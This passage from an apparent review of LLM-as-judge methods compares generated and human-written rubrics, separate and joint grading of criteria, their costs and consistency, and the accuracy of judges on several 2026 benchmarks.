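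This is plausible, but a valid question can lower agreement for other reasons. Qwen2.5 7B is a weak judge and may have answered some good questions wrongly. The experts may also have noticed a failure and thought it unimportant. The researchers picked these questions because removing them had made the largest difference, so some will have been selected by chance. The result is a good reason not to discard a question just because it correlates poorly with overall ratings. To show that such a question is useful, researchers would need human answers to it.

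### Generated and human-written rubrics on hard pairs

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had generated, and with one written by people. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, covering conversation, coding, science and maths, instruction following and safety. They kept pairs likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting. Two annotators each wrote a rubric for every instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no questions.

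| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The figures are the percentage of pairs on which the judge chose the response people preferred, so guessing gives 50%. Every judge did better with a generated rubric than with none, which supports the claim. But the judges gained only 1.6 to 4.4 points, apart from DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, which scored well below chance without a rubric. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gains could be noise. Replacing the generated rubric with a human-written one added another 22 to 28 points.

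Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap with human-written ones. When GPT-4o-mini used 32 generated rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. Two rounds of refinement also made almost no difference. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two questions picked at random from the human-written rubrics, compared with 58.0% with a full generated rubric.

Human evaluators also did worse with generated rubrics. On a sample of 100 pairs, they chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% as a judge. The gap is therefore hard to attribute to judges being unable to apply a rubric, although the study didn't test the human evaluators without one.

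The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary responses, because Zhang and colleagues chose difficult pairs. The people who wrote the rubrics may also have shared standards with the people who labelled the pairs, particularly about when a model should refuse a request. A model that writes rubrics has to guess those standards. But a grader is most useful on difficult pairs, and most judges using the generated rubrics were not far above chance on these.

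### Missed constraints

Zhang and colleagues compared the questions from five generators with human-written ones. The generators recovered between 26% and 54% of the human questions. CheckEval recovered the most, probably because people supply its broad criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated questions matched no human question. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh because a question had to check exactly the same thing as a human one to match, so even a sensible question that was slightly broader counted as a hallucination.

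The constraints that generators miss are often ones the user implied but didn't state. In one example, the user asks what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checks the arithmetic using whatever rate the response assumes, so a response that makes up a rate of 3% beats one that asks.

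The same problem led to very poor results on safety. One request was for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human-written rubric required a refusal, while the generated one checked whether the response included all the details. Generators that treat every request as a list of things to deliver will keep making this mistake.

### Invented requirements

A generated checklist can also include requirements that the user never set. In one InFoBench task, the user wants to know which programming language a line of code is in. The experts gave a response 5 out of 5, and so did the judge, Qwen2.5 7B, when it had no checklist. The generated checklist included questions about whether the response recognised the `printf` function as characteristic of C and the syntax as typical of C-style languages. The judge's rating fell once it had to answer these questions.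 A reply of just "C" would have failed both, even though it answers the user's question.

Invented requirements cause the most error under the all-met score, because a response that fails any one question fails overall. If each of ten questions wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses (0.95¹⁰) will pass.

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, built 12 simulated cloud computing systems with known security problems and graded reports on them. Some reports were correct, and the rest each had one planted flaw. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist. A checklist of six hand-written questions passed 96% of the correct reports, while a checklist of twelve questions written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4%. Both checklists failed all of the flawed reports. Nearly every generated question that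 failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

The comparison favours the hand-written questions, because their author knew which problems the researchers had planted, while Opus worked only from an inventory of each system. Without a checklist, the judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed every correct report but also every report that had left out a finding.

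Asgari and colleagues also tested generated checklists on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries that should stick to a source text. Human annotators had marked which responses contained unsupported claims. Opus wrote one list of ten questions for the whole dataset, and the judge used the first three, the first six or all ten. The last column of this table shows the balanced accuracy for whole responses.

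| Questions | Faithful responses passed | Unfaithful responses caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 84% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 76% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 68% |

A checklist of three questions did about as well as no checklist, and a checklist of ten did much worse. One of the ten questions was whether the response avoided any conclusion that went beyond what the source directly supports. About half of the faithful answers failed it, because answering from several passages takes some light inference, which the annotators had accepted. On SummEdits, a dataset of conversation summaries, balanced accuracy fell less, from 84% with no checklist to 80% with ten questions. Each dataset had one checklist for all its responses, so these results are a weaker test of the claim than results from checklists written for individual instructions.

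Part of the decline in performance on RAGTruth came from requiring a response to meet every point on the checklist. When the judge read the same ten points as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses.

A model can also add requirements when it edits criteria that people wrote. This may explain why expanding the ResearchRubrics criteria lowered macro-F1. Sharma and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in meaning and emphasis. If the experts used the original wording, even a perfect judge would disagree with them whenever a response met the original criterion but not a stricter rewrite. Separately, letting the judge give partial credit lowered macro-F1 by 0.15 to 0.19.

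### Questions that don't separate responses

An accurate checklist can't help an evaluator choose between two responses that both satisfy every item. This is especially likely to happen when the questions are vague. In Furuhashi and colleagues' study, one baseline checklist for an instruction about working productively from home included a question about whether the suggestions were "actionable and clear", which most competent responses would pass. A longer checklist had one about whether the response gave guidance on setting goals or prioritising tasks. That question would separate more responses, but it may also require more than the user wanted.

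Human-written rubrics have this problem too. In one RubricBench pair about drinking water, both responses met every item in the human-written rubric. The judge chose the one it thought fit better with "healthy hydration practices", which wasn't in the rubric. Forcing the judge to choose hides the tie and makes the result depend on the overall opinion that the checklist was supposed to replace. Scoring each response by the share of items it met would at least have shown that the two were equal.

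### Attempts to improve generation

Showing the generator a good and a bad response is one way to get questions that separate them. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a model an instruction with a preferred and a rejected response, and asked it to write a rubric that explained the preference using explicit rules and broader principles of quality. They then had the model use the rubric to choose between the responses, and discarded the rubric if the model chose the rejected response. They trained small models on the remaining examples, one to write a rubric from the instruction alone and another to judge responses with it.

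Liu and colleagues also compared judging with and without a rubric, using models they hadn't trained. Across ten benchmarks, average accuracy was 71.3% with a generated rubric and 64.9% without one. About 70% of the total gain came from two benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5% on the one for precise instructions, and from 63.4% to 79.6% on the one for staying on topic. The average gain on the other eight was 2.3 points. On the ordinary conversations in RewardBench, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

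That comparison also added a second model, since GPT-4.1 mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the outputs. Some of the gain may have come from GPT-4.1 mini's better reading of the instructions rather than from having a checklist.

Another approach is to find and fix loopholes in a rubric before using it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad response that satisfies every criterion, and another confirms that the response is bad. A third model then repairs the rubric. The system accepts the repair only if the bad response now fails and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It repeats this process for up to seven rounds. In one example, the first rubric checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric catches the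 error.

Across nine sets of response pairs, the judge picked the better response 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, compared with 73.0% with RocketEval, 71.0% with TICK and 70.1% with rubrics from a single prompt. Rubrics from the small model that Liu and colleagues had trained gave 68.0%, though the single-prompt rubrics came from a larger model. Having the attacking model write an actual bad response seems to matter, because accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible faults, which amounts to a model criticising its own rubric. Yang and colleagues didn't test the judge without a rubric, so their results show that some generated rubrics are better than others, but not whether any of them is better than no rubric.

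Their results also suggest that a generator's knowledge matters a great deal. They kept GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and varied the generator, which wrote the rubrics from a single prompt. On JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, accuracy was 61.5% with rubrics from GPT-4.1 and 85.4% with rubrics from GLM-5.1. A generator that can solve the problem can put the answer in the rubric, which would explain much of this difference. The attacks had little left to fix in GLM-5.1's rubrics, adding 0.9 points, compared with 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's.

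Simply asking a model to review a rubric is risky. When Claude Opus reviewed Asgari and colleagues' hand-written security questions, it added requirements such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across their experiments, such reviews deleted 186 questions. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other question caught, and only 2 had helped to fail a correct report. Review was safe only when the model could delete questions but not add or reword them. Han and Kim's CalibratedRubric method also deletes items, in this case those that judges can't agree on, and this raised agreement with human labels.

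### Where generated checklists help

The benefit varies a lot by task. Here are DeepSeek-V3.2's results on RubricBench, using the OpenRubrics prompts for the two rubric columns:

| Task | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 32.3% | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| Conversation | 26.5% | 61.3% | 79.7% |
| Coding | 46.9% | 58.7% | 92.6% |
| Science and maths | 56.0% | 55.6% | 89.2% |
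| Safety | 33.8% | 31.3% | 95.0% |

Checklists written by a model most clearly improve evaluation when the instruction spells out several constraints and the judge, choosing between two responses, might otherwise pick the more polished one. On these instructions, the generated rubrics gave DeepSeek most of the benefit of human-written ones. That result comes from only about 100 pairs, but OpenRubrics also reports a large gain on precise instructions. Generated checklists are much less reliable when the important requirement is unstated, as it often is in safety. For science and maths, they probably help only if the generator knows the answer.

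The evidence on ordinary conversation conflicts. DeepSeek gained 35 points on pairs that Zhang and colleagues chose to mislead judges, while the judge in the OpenRubrics comparison lost 10 on RewardBench's ordinary pairs. That judge was already right about 90% of the time without a rubric, so its accuracy could rise only a little, but a bad question could lower it a lot. For ratings on a scale, Furuhashi and colleagues' results give no good reason to expect an improvement.

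The evidence is less clear on which judges benefit. On RubricBench, the two judges that did worst without a checklist gained the most, and the stronger ones gained little. But in Furuhashi and colleagues' study, the small judges improved only slightly on LLMBar. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in that study, was among those that gained from using checklists selectively. Most of these judges are at least a year old, and current ones may need a checklist less. The Opus 5.5 results show that a recent model can still write a bad checklist.

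A team that wants to use generated checklists should test them on its own task. It can run the judge with and without the checklists on a few hundred responses that people have labelled, then compare what share of the good responses the judge passes and what share of the bad ones it catches. If a checklist catches more bad responses but fails many good ones, deleting the questions responsible is safer than asking the model to rewrite the list.

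## Asking about the criteria one at a time or all together

The main choice in presenting a rubric to the judge is between separate grading, with one call per criterion, and joint grading, with one call for the whole rubric. Smaller choices are whether the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, what order the criteria come in, whether to allow two verdicts or three, and whether the judge may decline to answer.

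*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for rubric grading that makes these choices explicit. By default, the software sends each criterion in its own call, runs the calls in parallel, and asks for a short explanation with every verdict. It also shuffles the answer options, in case the judge favours whichever comes first. A criterion can have two possible answers, a scale of levels, or a set of unordered categories. Users can adjust how much the judge reasons and show it graded examples. Five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in grading college chemistry answers from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 of its 819 verdicts but making 32 correct ones wrong.

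### What separate calls cost

Suppose 500 responses each need grading on six criteria. Grading each criterion separately takes 3,000 calls, compared with 500 for grading them together. But separate grading costs less than six times as much, because providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word) rather than by the call.

Suppose a judge checks 500 responses against six criteria each. Its standing instructions take 1,600 tokens, the user's instruction and the response take 700 together, and each criterion takes 50. A call that covers one criterion then has 2,350 input tokens, and a call that covers all six has 2,600. Checking the criteria separately takes 3,000 calls and 7.05 million input tokens, while checking them together takes 500 calls and 1.3 million. The amount of output may hardly differ, because the judge has to write something about every criterion either way. At 200 tokens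 per verdict, the output is 600,000 tokens in both cases.

Many providers also offer *prompt caching*, a discount on the start of a prompt when a recent call began with the same text. The table assumes prices per million tokens of $0.20 for input, $0.02 for cached input and $1.20 for output.

| | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| No caching | $2.13 | $0.98 |
| Standing instructions cached | $1.27 | $0.84 |
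| Response cached as well | $0.95 | $0.84 |

The last row depends on how the team builds the prompt. The cache matches text only from the start of the prompt, so the response has to come before the criterion. One call about each response also has to go through before the other five start.

Actual costs follow a similar pattern. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three recent low-priced judges grade 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, both separately and jointly. Separate grading took 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.82 times as much with GPT-5.6 Luna ($1.84 against $1.01), 1.79 times as much with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Joint grading cut Luna's input from 12.1 million tokens to 3.9 million, but its output, which made up most of the cost, fell only from 867,000 to 572,000. The prompts put the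 criterion before the response, so the cache covered little beyond the standing instructions. Without caching, Luna's separate run would have cost $3.45.

Asking about each criterion in a separate call also means that a failed call loses fewer verdicts. With DeepSeek, nine failed separate calls lost nine verdicts, while five failed joint calls lost 24.

### RubricEval's comparison

Pan and colleagues compared the two ways of grading on part of their benchmark, RubricEval. They prompted two judges to give a verdict either immediately or after reasoning. The table gives balanced accuracy.

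| Set-up | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Separate, no reasoning | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| Joint, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| Joint, no reasoning | 61.0% | 63.4% |

Grading each criterion separately was 7 to 12 points better than grading them all together, and reasoning added another 7 to 9 points. For Qwen, one joint call with reasoning was about as good as separate calls without it.

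However, the way Pan and colleagues chose their test items favours separate grading. They had four judges each grade all the criteria in a rubric together, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, so the benchmark consists of criteria that cause trouble for joint grading. For the easier part, the labels are the unanimous verdicts of the same four judges when they graded each criterion separately, with reasoning. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so it is unsurprising that it scored 95.7% on this part with separate grading and reasoning, against 79.8% with joint grading.

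On the harder part, where two other models settled the labels, separate grading's lead over joint grading was only 4.2 points with GPT-4.1 as the judge (63.2% against 59.0%). With Qwen, the lead also shrank, from 10.8 points to 5.2. On hard items that involved instructions a developer sets before the conversation starts, both judges did better with joint grading, by 6 and 4 points.

The set-up also affects how much a score depends on the choice of judge. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same set of responses from Qwen2.5-7B. With joint grading and no reasoning, the scores ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate grading and reasoning, they ranged from 62% to 74%. The narrower range doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, since Han and Kim found that judges can agree more with each other without agreeing more with people.

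### Rubric interference

One possible reason for joint grading's errors is *rubric interference*, which means that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the same call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sets out four tests for it. Take the question of whether the café email is calm:

- Expansion: ask the question alone, then with the rest of the rubric.
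- Subsetting: ask it alongside two other criteria, then alongside those two and five more.
- Reordering: keep the same criteria and change their order.
- Noise: add criteria that belong to an unrelated conversation.

The email stays the same throughout, so the answer should too.

The researchers ran the tests on several datasets, including HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria. They used at most ten criteria per conversation. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them separately or together, but all of its verdicts matched on only 36% of conversations. Repeated runs agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation doesn't explain the differences.

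The 36% is less bad than it seems, because a single changed verdict counts against the whole rubric. If about 11% of verdicts change at random, a rubric with eight or nine criteria will keep all its verdicts only 34% to 38% of the time. Even with 98% agreement on each criterion, only about 84% of such rubrics would have no changes. The test set was also small, with 50 of the 500 conversations, so 36% is just 18 conversations.

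Reordering the criteria changed 10.0% of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, and adding irrelevant ones changed 10.8%. Both figures are close to the 11.3% for expansion, so the judge may be reacting to almost any change in the list rather than to the meaning of particular criteria. Joint and separate scores also seem to differ more when the list is longer. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate ones by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight.

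### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same researchers propose a training method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, or SARA. It treats the judge's behaviour on single criteria as the standard for joint grading, so it needs no gold labels and no stronger model. Each round works like this:

1. The judge grades a response against several criteria in one call, writing a short analysis and a verdict for each. The criteria come in random order, sometimes with irrelevant ones added.
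2. A program separates the analyses from everything else in the output, such as the verdicts and headings.
3. A slowly changing copy of the judge, called the teacher, reads each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt. At each token, it produces a set of probabilities for what comes next.
4. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, which it computes with all the criteria in view, towards the teacher's.
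5. For the verdicts and headings, training instead keeps the judge close to the teacher's probabilities with all the criteria in view. This preserves the format.
6. The teacher's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the judge's new ones, and the next round begins.

The quantity that training reduces is

loss = D(analyses) + 0.4 × D(verdicts and headings)

where D is the average distance between the judge's probabilities and the teacher's. Without the second term, the judge stopped producing usable output within tens of steps. SARA never pushes a joint verdict directly towards the separate one. It changes the analysis and relies on the verdict to follow.

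This table gives the share of samples on which every joint verdict matched the separate one.

| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 18% | 12% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 34% | 22% | 59% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 38% | 23% | 52% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 25% | 42% |

With SARA, Qwen3-32B's agreement per criterion on HealthBench fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that yes-or-no verdicts provide less information for training. But Qwen3-14B started almost as high, at 87.4%, and reached 90.3%. The test set had only 50 conversations, so either result could be due to chance.

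A simpler method did about as well on ResearchQA. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce its separate analyses, joined into one output. Its joint verdicts then all matched on 54% of samples, compared with 52% for SARA. SARA's advantage was that it changed the judge's verdicts less from what they were before training.

SARA also reduces some of the savings from joint grading, because the trained judges write more. Qwen3-32B's average output on HealthBench rose from 466 tokens to 762. The method worked much less well when Qwen3-14B reasoned in a hidden block before answering, as many current judges do. In that setting, the share of fully matching samples on ResearchQA rose only from 22% to 29%.

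### Whether separate verdicts are more accurate

Interference results alone can't show that separate grading is better, because they use the judge's own separate verdicts as the standard. They measure only consistency, and a judge that marks every criterion as met would be perfectly consistent however many of those answers were wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that seeing related criteria together may give a judge useful context.

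The SARA experiments on HealthBench used GPT-4.1 as an outside reference. Qwen3-32B's separate verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often than its joint verdicts did (83.0% against 81.5%). For Qwen3-8B, the joint verdicts agreed more often (77.3% against 72.9%), but SARA lowered the joint figure to 73.1%. If GPT-4.1 is a fair guide, SARA made Qwen3-8B more consistent by bringing its joint verdicts closer to its less accurate separate ones.

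RubricEval is better evidence on this question because it checks verdicts against reference labels, even though its choice of items exaggerates the gap. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that joint grading was less accurate, in seven of eight settings. Its gold labels for medical and scientific answers came from the majority vote of three stronger models. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient under joint grading. It correctly passed more of the criteria that answers met but caught fewer violations. The shift was largest for criteria in the early and middle parts of the rubric. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

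Rao and Callison-Burch used the newest judges and labels from people, and found no overall advantage for either method. They tested three judges on nine sets of material, which gave 27 comparisons. Joint grading was more accurate in 13, separate grading in 11, and three were exact ties. On the two sets with only yes-or-no criteria, chemistry answers and medical replies, the differences ranged from 0.9 points in favour of separate grading to 2.2 in favour of joint grading.

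Only two of the 27 differences remained significant after the main correction for multiple comparisons, and both favoured joint grading. They came from essays by English learners, which people had marked on a five-point scale. With joint grading, Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Both judges had been marking too harshly, and joint grading raised their marks. Luna's average went from 1.28 levels below the human average to 1.05 below. With the essays excluded, none of the three judges showed a clear difference between the methods.

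Grading all the criteria together may often make a judge more generous, which makes a harsh judge more accurate and a lenient one less so. The older judge models that Huynh and colleagues tested also leaned towards "yes" when they answered every question in one call. But DeepSeek became slightly harsher on the essays.

Luna was equally accurate with both methods, but its verdicts differed on 24.3% of pairs. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without a change of method, since repeating the joint run on a sample changed 13.8% of verdicts. The changes caused by the method seem to have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out.

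Grading each criterion separately is safer with a small or older judge. With a current judge and a short rubric, there is little reason to expect separate grading to be more accurate. This may not hold for a rubric with 30 criteria, because the rubrics in Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison had no more than about ten. A team that finds no difference between the two methods on its own labelled responses can use the cheaper one.

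### Reasoning before or after the verdict

Pan and colleagues found a clear benefit from reasoning before the verdict, but they compared it only with giving no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, which gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then give a verdict that follows from it. An explanation written after the verdict can neither mislead the judge in this way nor correct the verdict.

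Five out of eight is weak evidence for changing a prompt. Verdict-first judging also raised pass recall and lowered violation recall, so it would be a poor choice for a team that wants to catch more violations.

### The order of the criteria

The order of the criteria matters only when a single call grades several of them. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), models scored business ventures on nine criteria, which the researchers listed in different orders. With 30 runs for each order, GPT-5's scores shifted significantly on five of the nine criteria, and GPT-4o's on all nine. The paper recommends randomising the order. A team comparing two systems should grade both with the criteria in the same random order for each instruction, so that the order doesn't favour one of them.

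A more thorough remedy is to average the scores over several orders so that each criterion appears equally often in each position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests a version in which the grader reads a text 12 times to score six criteria. For the 500 responses in the example, that would take 6,000 calls, twice as many as grading every criterion separately.

### Two verdicts or three

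*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports, compared three judges with people on 3,695 verdicts. Like Sharma and colleagues, it found higher agreement with two possible verdicts than with three. But its judges always chose from three labels, and the researchers later counted "partially satisfied" as not satisfied for both the judges and the people. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that judges read the reports more carefully when they have fewer choices.

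A third label can work if it has a clear meaning. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, separates responses that contradict a criterion from those that merely fail to meet it. Across 39,698 response-criterion pairs, average agreement between judgments fell only from 94.1% with two labels to 92.3% with three. For the café, the third label would distinguish an email that says the café is open, which is the more dangerous mistake, from one that leaves out the dates.

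### Leave to abstain

Sometimes a response doesn't give the judge enough information to decide whether it meets a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software lets the judge answer "cannot assess", and the user chooses how to score that answer. Suppose a response meets four of six equally weighted criteria and fails one, and the judge can't assess the last. Leaving out the last criterion gives a score of 4/5 (0.80), counting it as a failure gives 4/6 (0.67), and half credit gives 4.5/6 (0.75). Leaving it out can reward a response for being vague, so counting it as a failure is better when the user asked for the missing information.

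Judges seldom abstain when given the option. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of separate and joint grading, the three judges each abstained on 12 to 36 of the 5,003 pairs. Sixteen of DeepSeek's 36 abstentions in joint grading came from one set of dialogue replies, on which it abstained only once when grading the criteria separately.

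## How accurate judges are on single criteria

The score depends on whether the judge can correctly decide if a response meets a single criterion, however a team arranges its calls. Three benchmarks from 2026 test this by comparing judges' verdicts with gold labels. Well-known judges scored between 56% and 95%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the cases.

### Criteria that judges disagree on

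RubricEval (Pan and colleagues, March 2026) starts with 4,273 instructions from existing benchmarks and 20,685 criteria that people wrote or checked. Some instructions only set several constraints. Others have conditional constraints, carry constraints over from earlier in a conversation, or include a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. One of nine open models answered each instruction, so the failures are ones that models really made, unlike those in LLMBar, where many of the wrong responses answer a different instruction.

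Pan and colleagues filtered the criteria down to 3,486 verdicts, starting with four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The easy set has the 2,034 criteria on which the four disagreed in joint grading but agreed in a second round with separate grading. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. The hard set has the 1,452 criteria on which these two models agreed, and the researchers discarded the others.

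The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges they tested.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set | Part in building the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | Labelled the hard set |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% | Labelled the hard set |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% | None |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | None |
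| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% | Filtered the cases |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | Filtered the cases |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, did little better than guessing on the hard set. But that set contains only the 7% of Pan and colleagues' original criteria that were selected because judges disagreed on them. On ordinary criteria, GPT-4o does far better. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), people checked 600 of its verdicts and agreed with 90.9%, weighted by the importance of each criterion. That figure is plain agreement, which can hide missed violations, but it reflects GPT-4o's everyday error rate much more closely than the hard-set result does.

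The filtering also lowers the scores of the judges used to do it. On every hard criterion, at least one of the four must have been wrong, so their average accuracy on the hard set can't have been above 75% in the second round. This partly explains the low scores for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but GPT-4o wasn't used in the filtering and did about as badly as Claude.

o3 has the opposite advantage, because every gold label in the hard set is a verdict that o3 itself gave after reading the other judges' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored only 73.6%, so it may not be worth much. Still, Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is the more convincing result.

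People who labelled a sample of 160 verdicts from the finished RubricEval benchmark agreed with 85.0% of its gold labels. A judge that always agreed with people would therefore score only about 85%, so RubricEval can't show which of the top judges is better.

### Ranking responses to the same instruction

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) uses mostly human labels. It has 842 instructions, with an average of 5.4 constraints each, and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Two annotators checked each response against every constraint, and a third person settled their disagreements. Code supplied the labels for instructions that came with a checking program.

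The benchmark tests whether a judge can put several responses to one instruction in the right order. One response ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every constraint and better on at least one. Suppose three versions of the café email differ as follows:

| | Correct dates | Calm tone | Doesn't name Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Email B | Yes | No | No |
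| Email C | No | Yes | Yes |

A ranks above B because it does everything B does and is also calm. A and C are not ranked, because only A has the right dates and only C leaves out Dan's name. Under this rule, called *Pareto dominance*, nobody has to decide which failure is worse, but the test leaves out the trade-offs that affect a share-met score.

All the responses to an instruction came from the same model, so a judge couldn't rank them correctly just by preferring one model's style. Annotators then removed pairs whose order was unclear, such as those where both responses broke a constraint but one broke it more badly. They kept 9,145 pairs (71.2%).

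Each judge graded all of a response's constraints in one call, and the share it marked as met determined the response's rank. Kendall's tau measures how well that ranking matched the labels.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | F1 for "met" | F1 for "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.755 | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.572 | 0.901 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.525 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
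| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.181 | 0.840 | 0.251 |

The first row comes from people who hadn't helped build the benchmark. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.609 would mean ordering about 80% of pairs correctly, and 0.755 would mean about 88%. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly behind people, although many other judges were much further behind.

Judges ranked responses less accurately when the instruction had more constraints or the conversation had four or more turns. They were also less accurate on responses from stronger models, which Wen and colleagues suggest are better and vary less. When two good responses differ on a single constraint, one wrong verdict is enough to tie them or reverse their order.

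The checklists did help. When judges compared whole responses without one, Gemini 3 Flash's tau fell from 0.572 to 0.513 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.395 to 0.288. People had corrected these checklists, so the results aren't evidence that checklists written by a model alone would help.

Better ranking had a fairly small effect on a practical task. Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions and had judges pick the best of eight responses to each. Gemini 3 Flash's picks met 85.1% of the constraints. Qwen2.5-7B's picks met 80.7%, although its tau on the benchmark was only 0.094.

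### Long reports and coding sessions

In *RubricEval* and *IF-RewardBench*, the judge mostly reads ordinary chatbot responses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) tests judges on much longer material with a benchmark called RuVerBench. Of its 2,458 verdicts, 1,615 are on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 are on coding trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens. A *trajectory* is the full record of an AI agent's work on a task, including its messages, its tool calls and their results.

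Peng and colleagues tested 18 judges in spring 2026, with one call per criterion. Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled every criterion. They agreed on 90.4% of the labels, and the researchers settled the rest. Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, calculated for each of four categories of criteria and then averaged.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
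| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |

On research reports, the best judge matched people, and a 27-billion-parameter model was only five points behind it. The judges differed much more on coding trajectories, where GPT-5.4 scored two points lower than on reports and Qwen3.5-27B almost 16 points lower. To check whether an agent always read a file before editing it, for example, a judge has to find every edit and look at what came before it. The evidence in a report is usually in fewer places.

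The coding and report data differ in more than length. The coding criteria cover things like tool use and project rules. The mix of labels is also very different, since agents met 83% of the coding criteria and the reports met only 39% of theirs.

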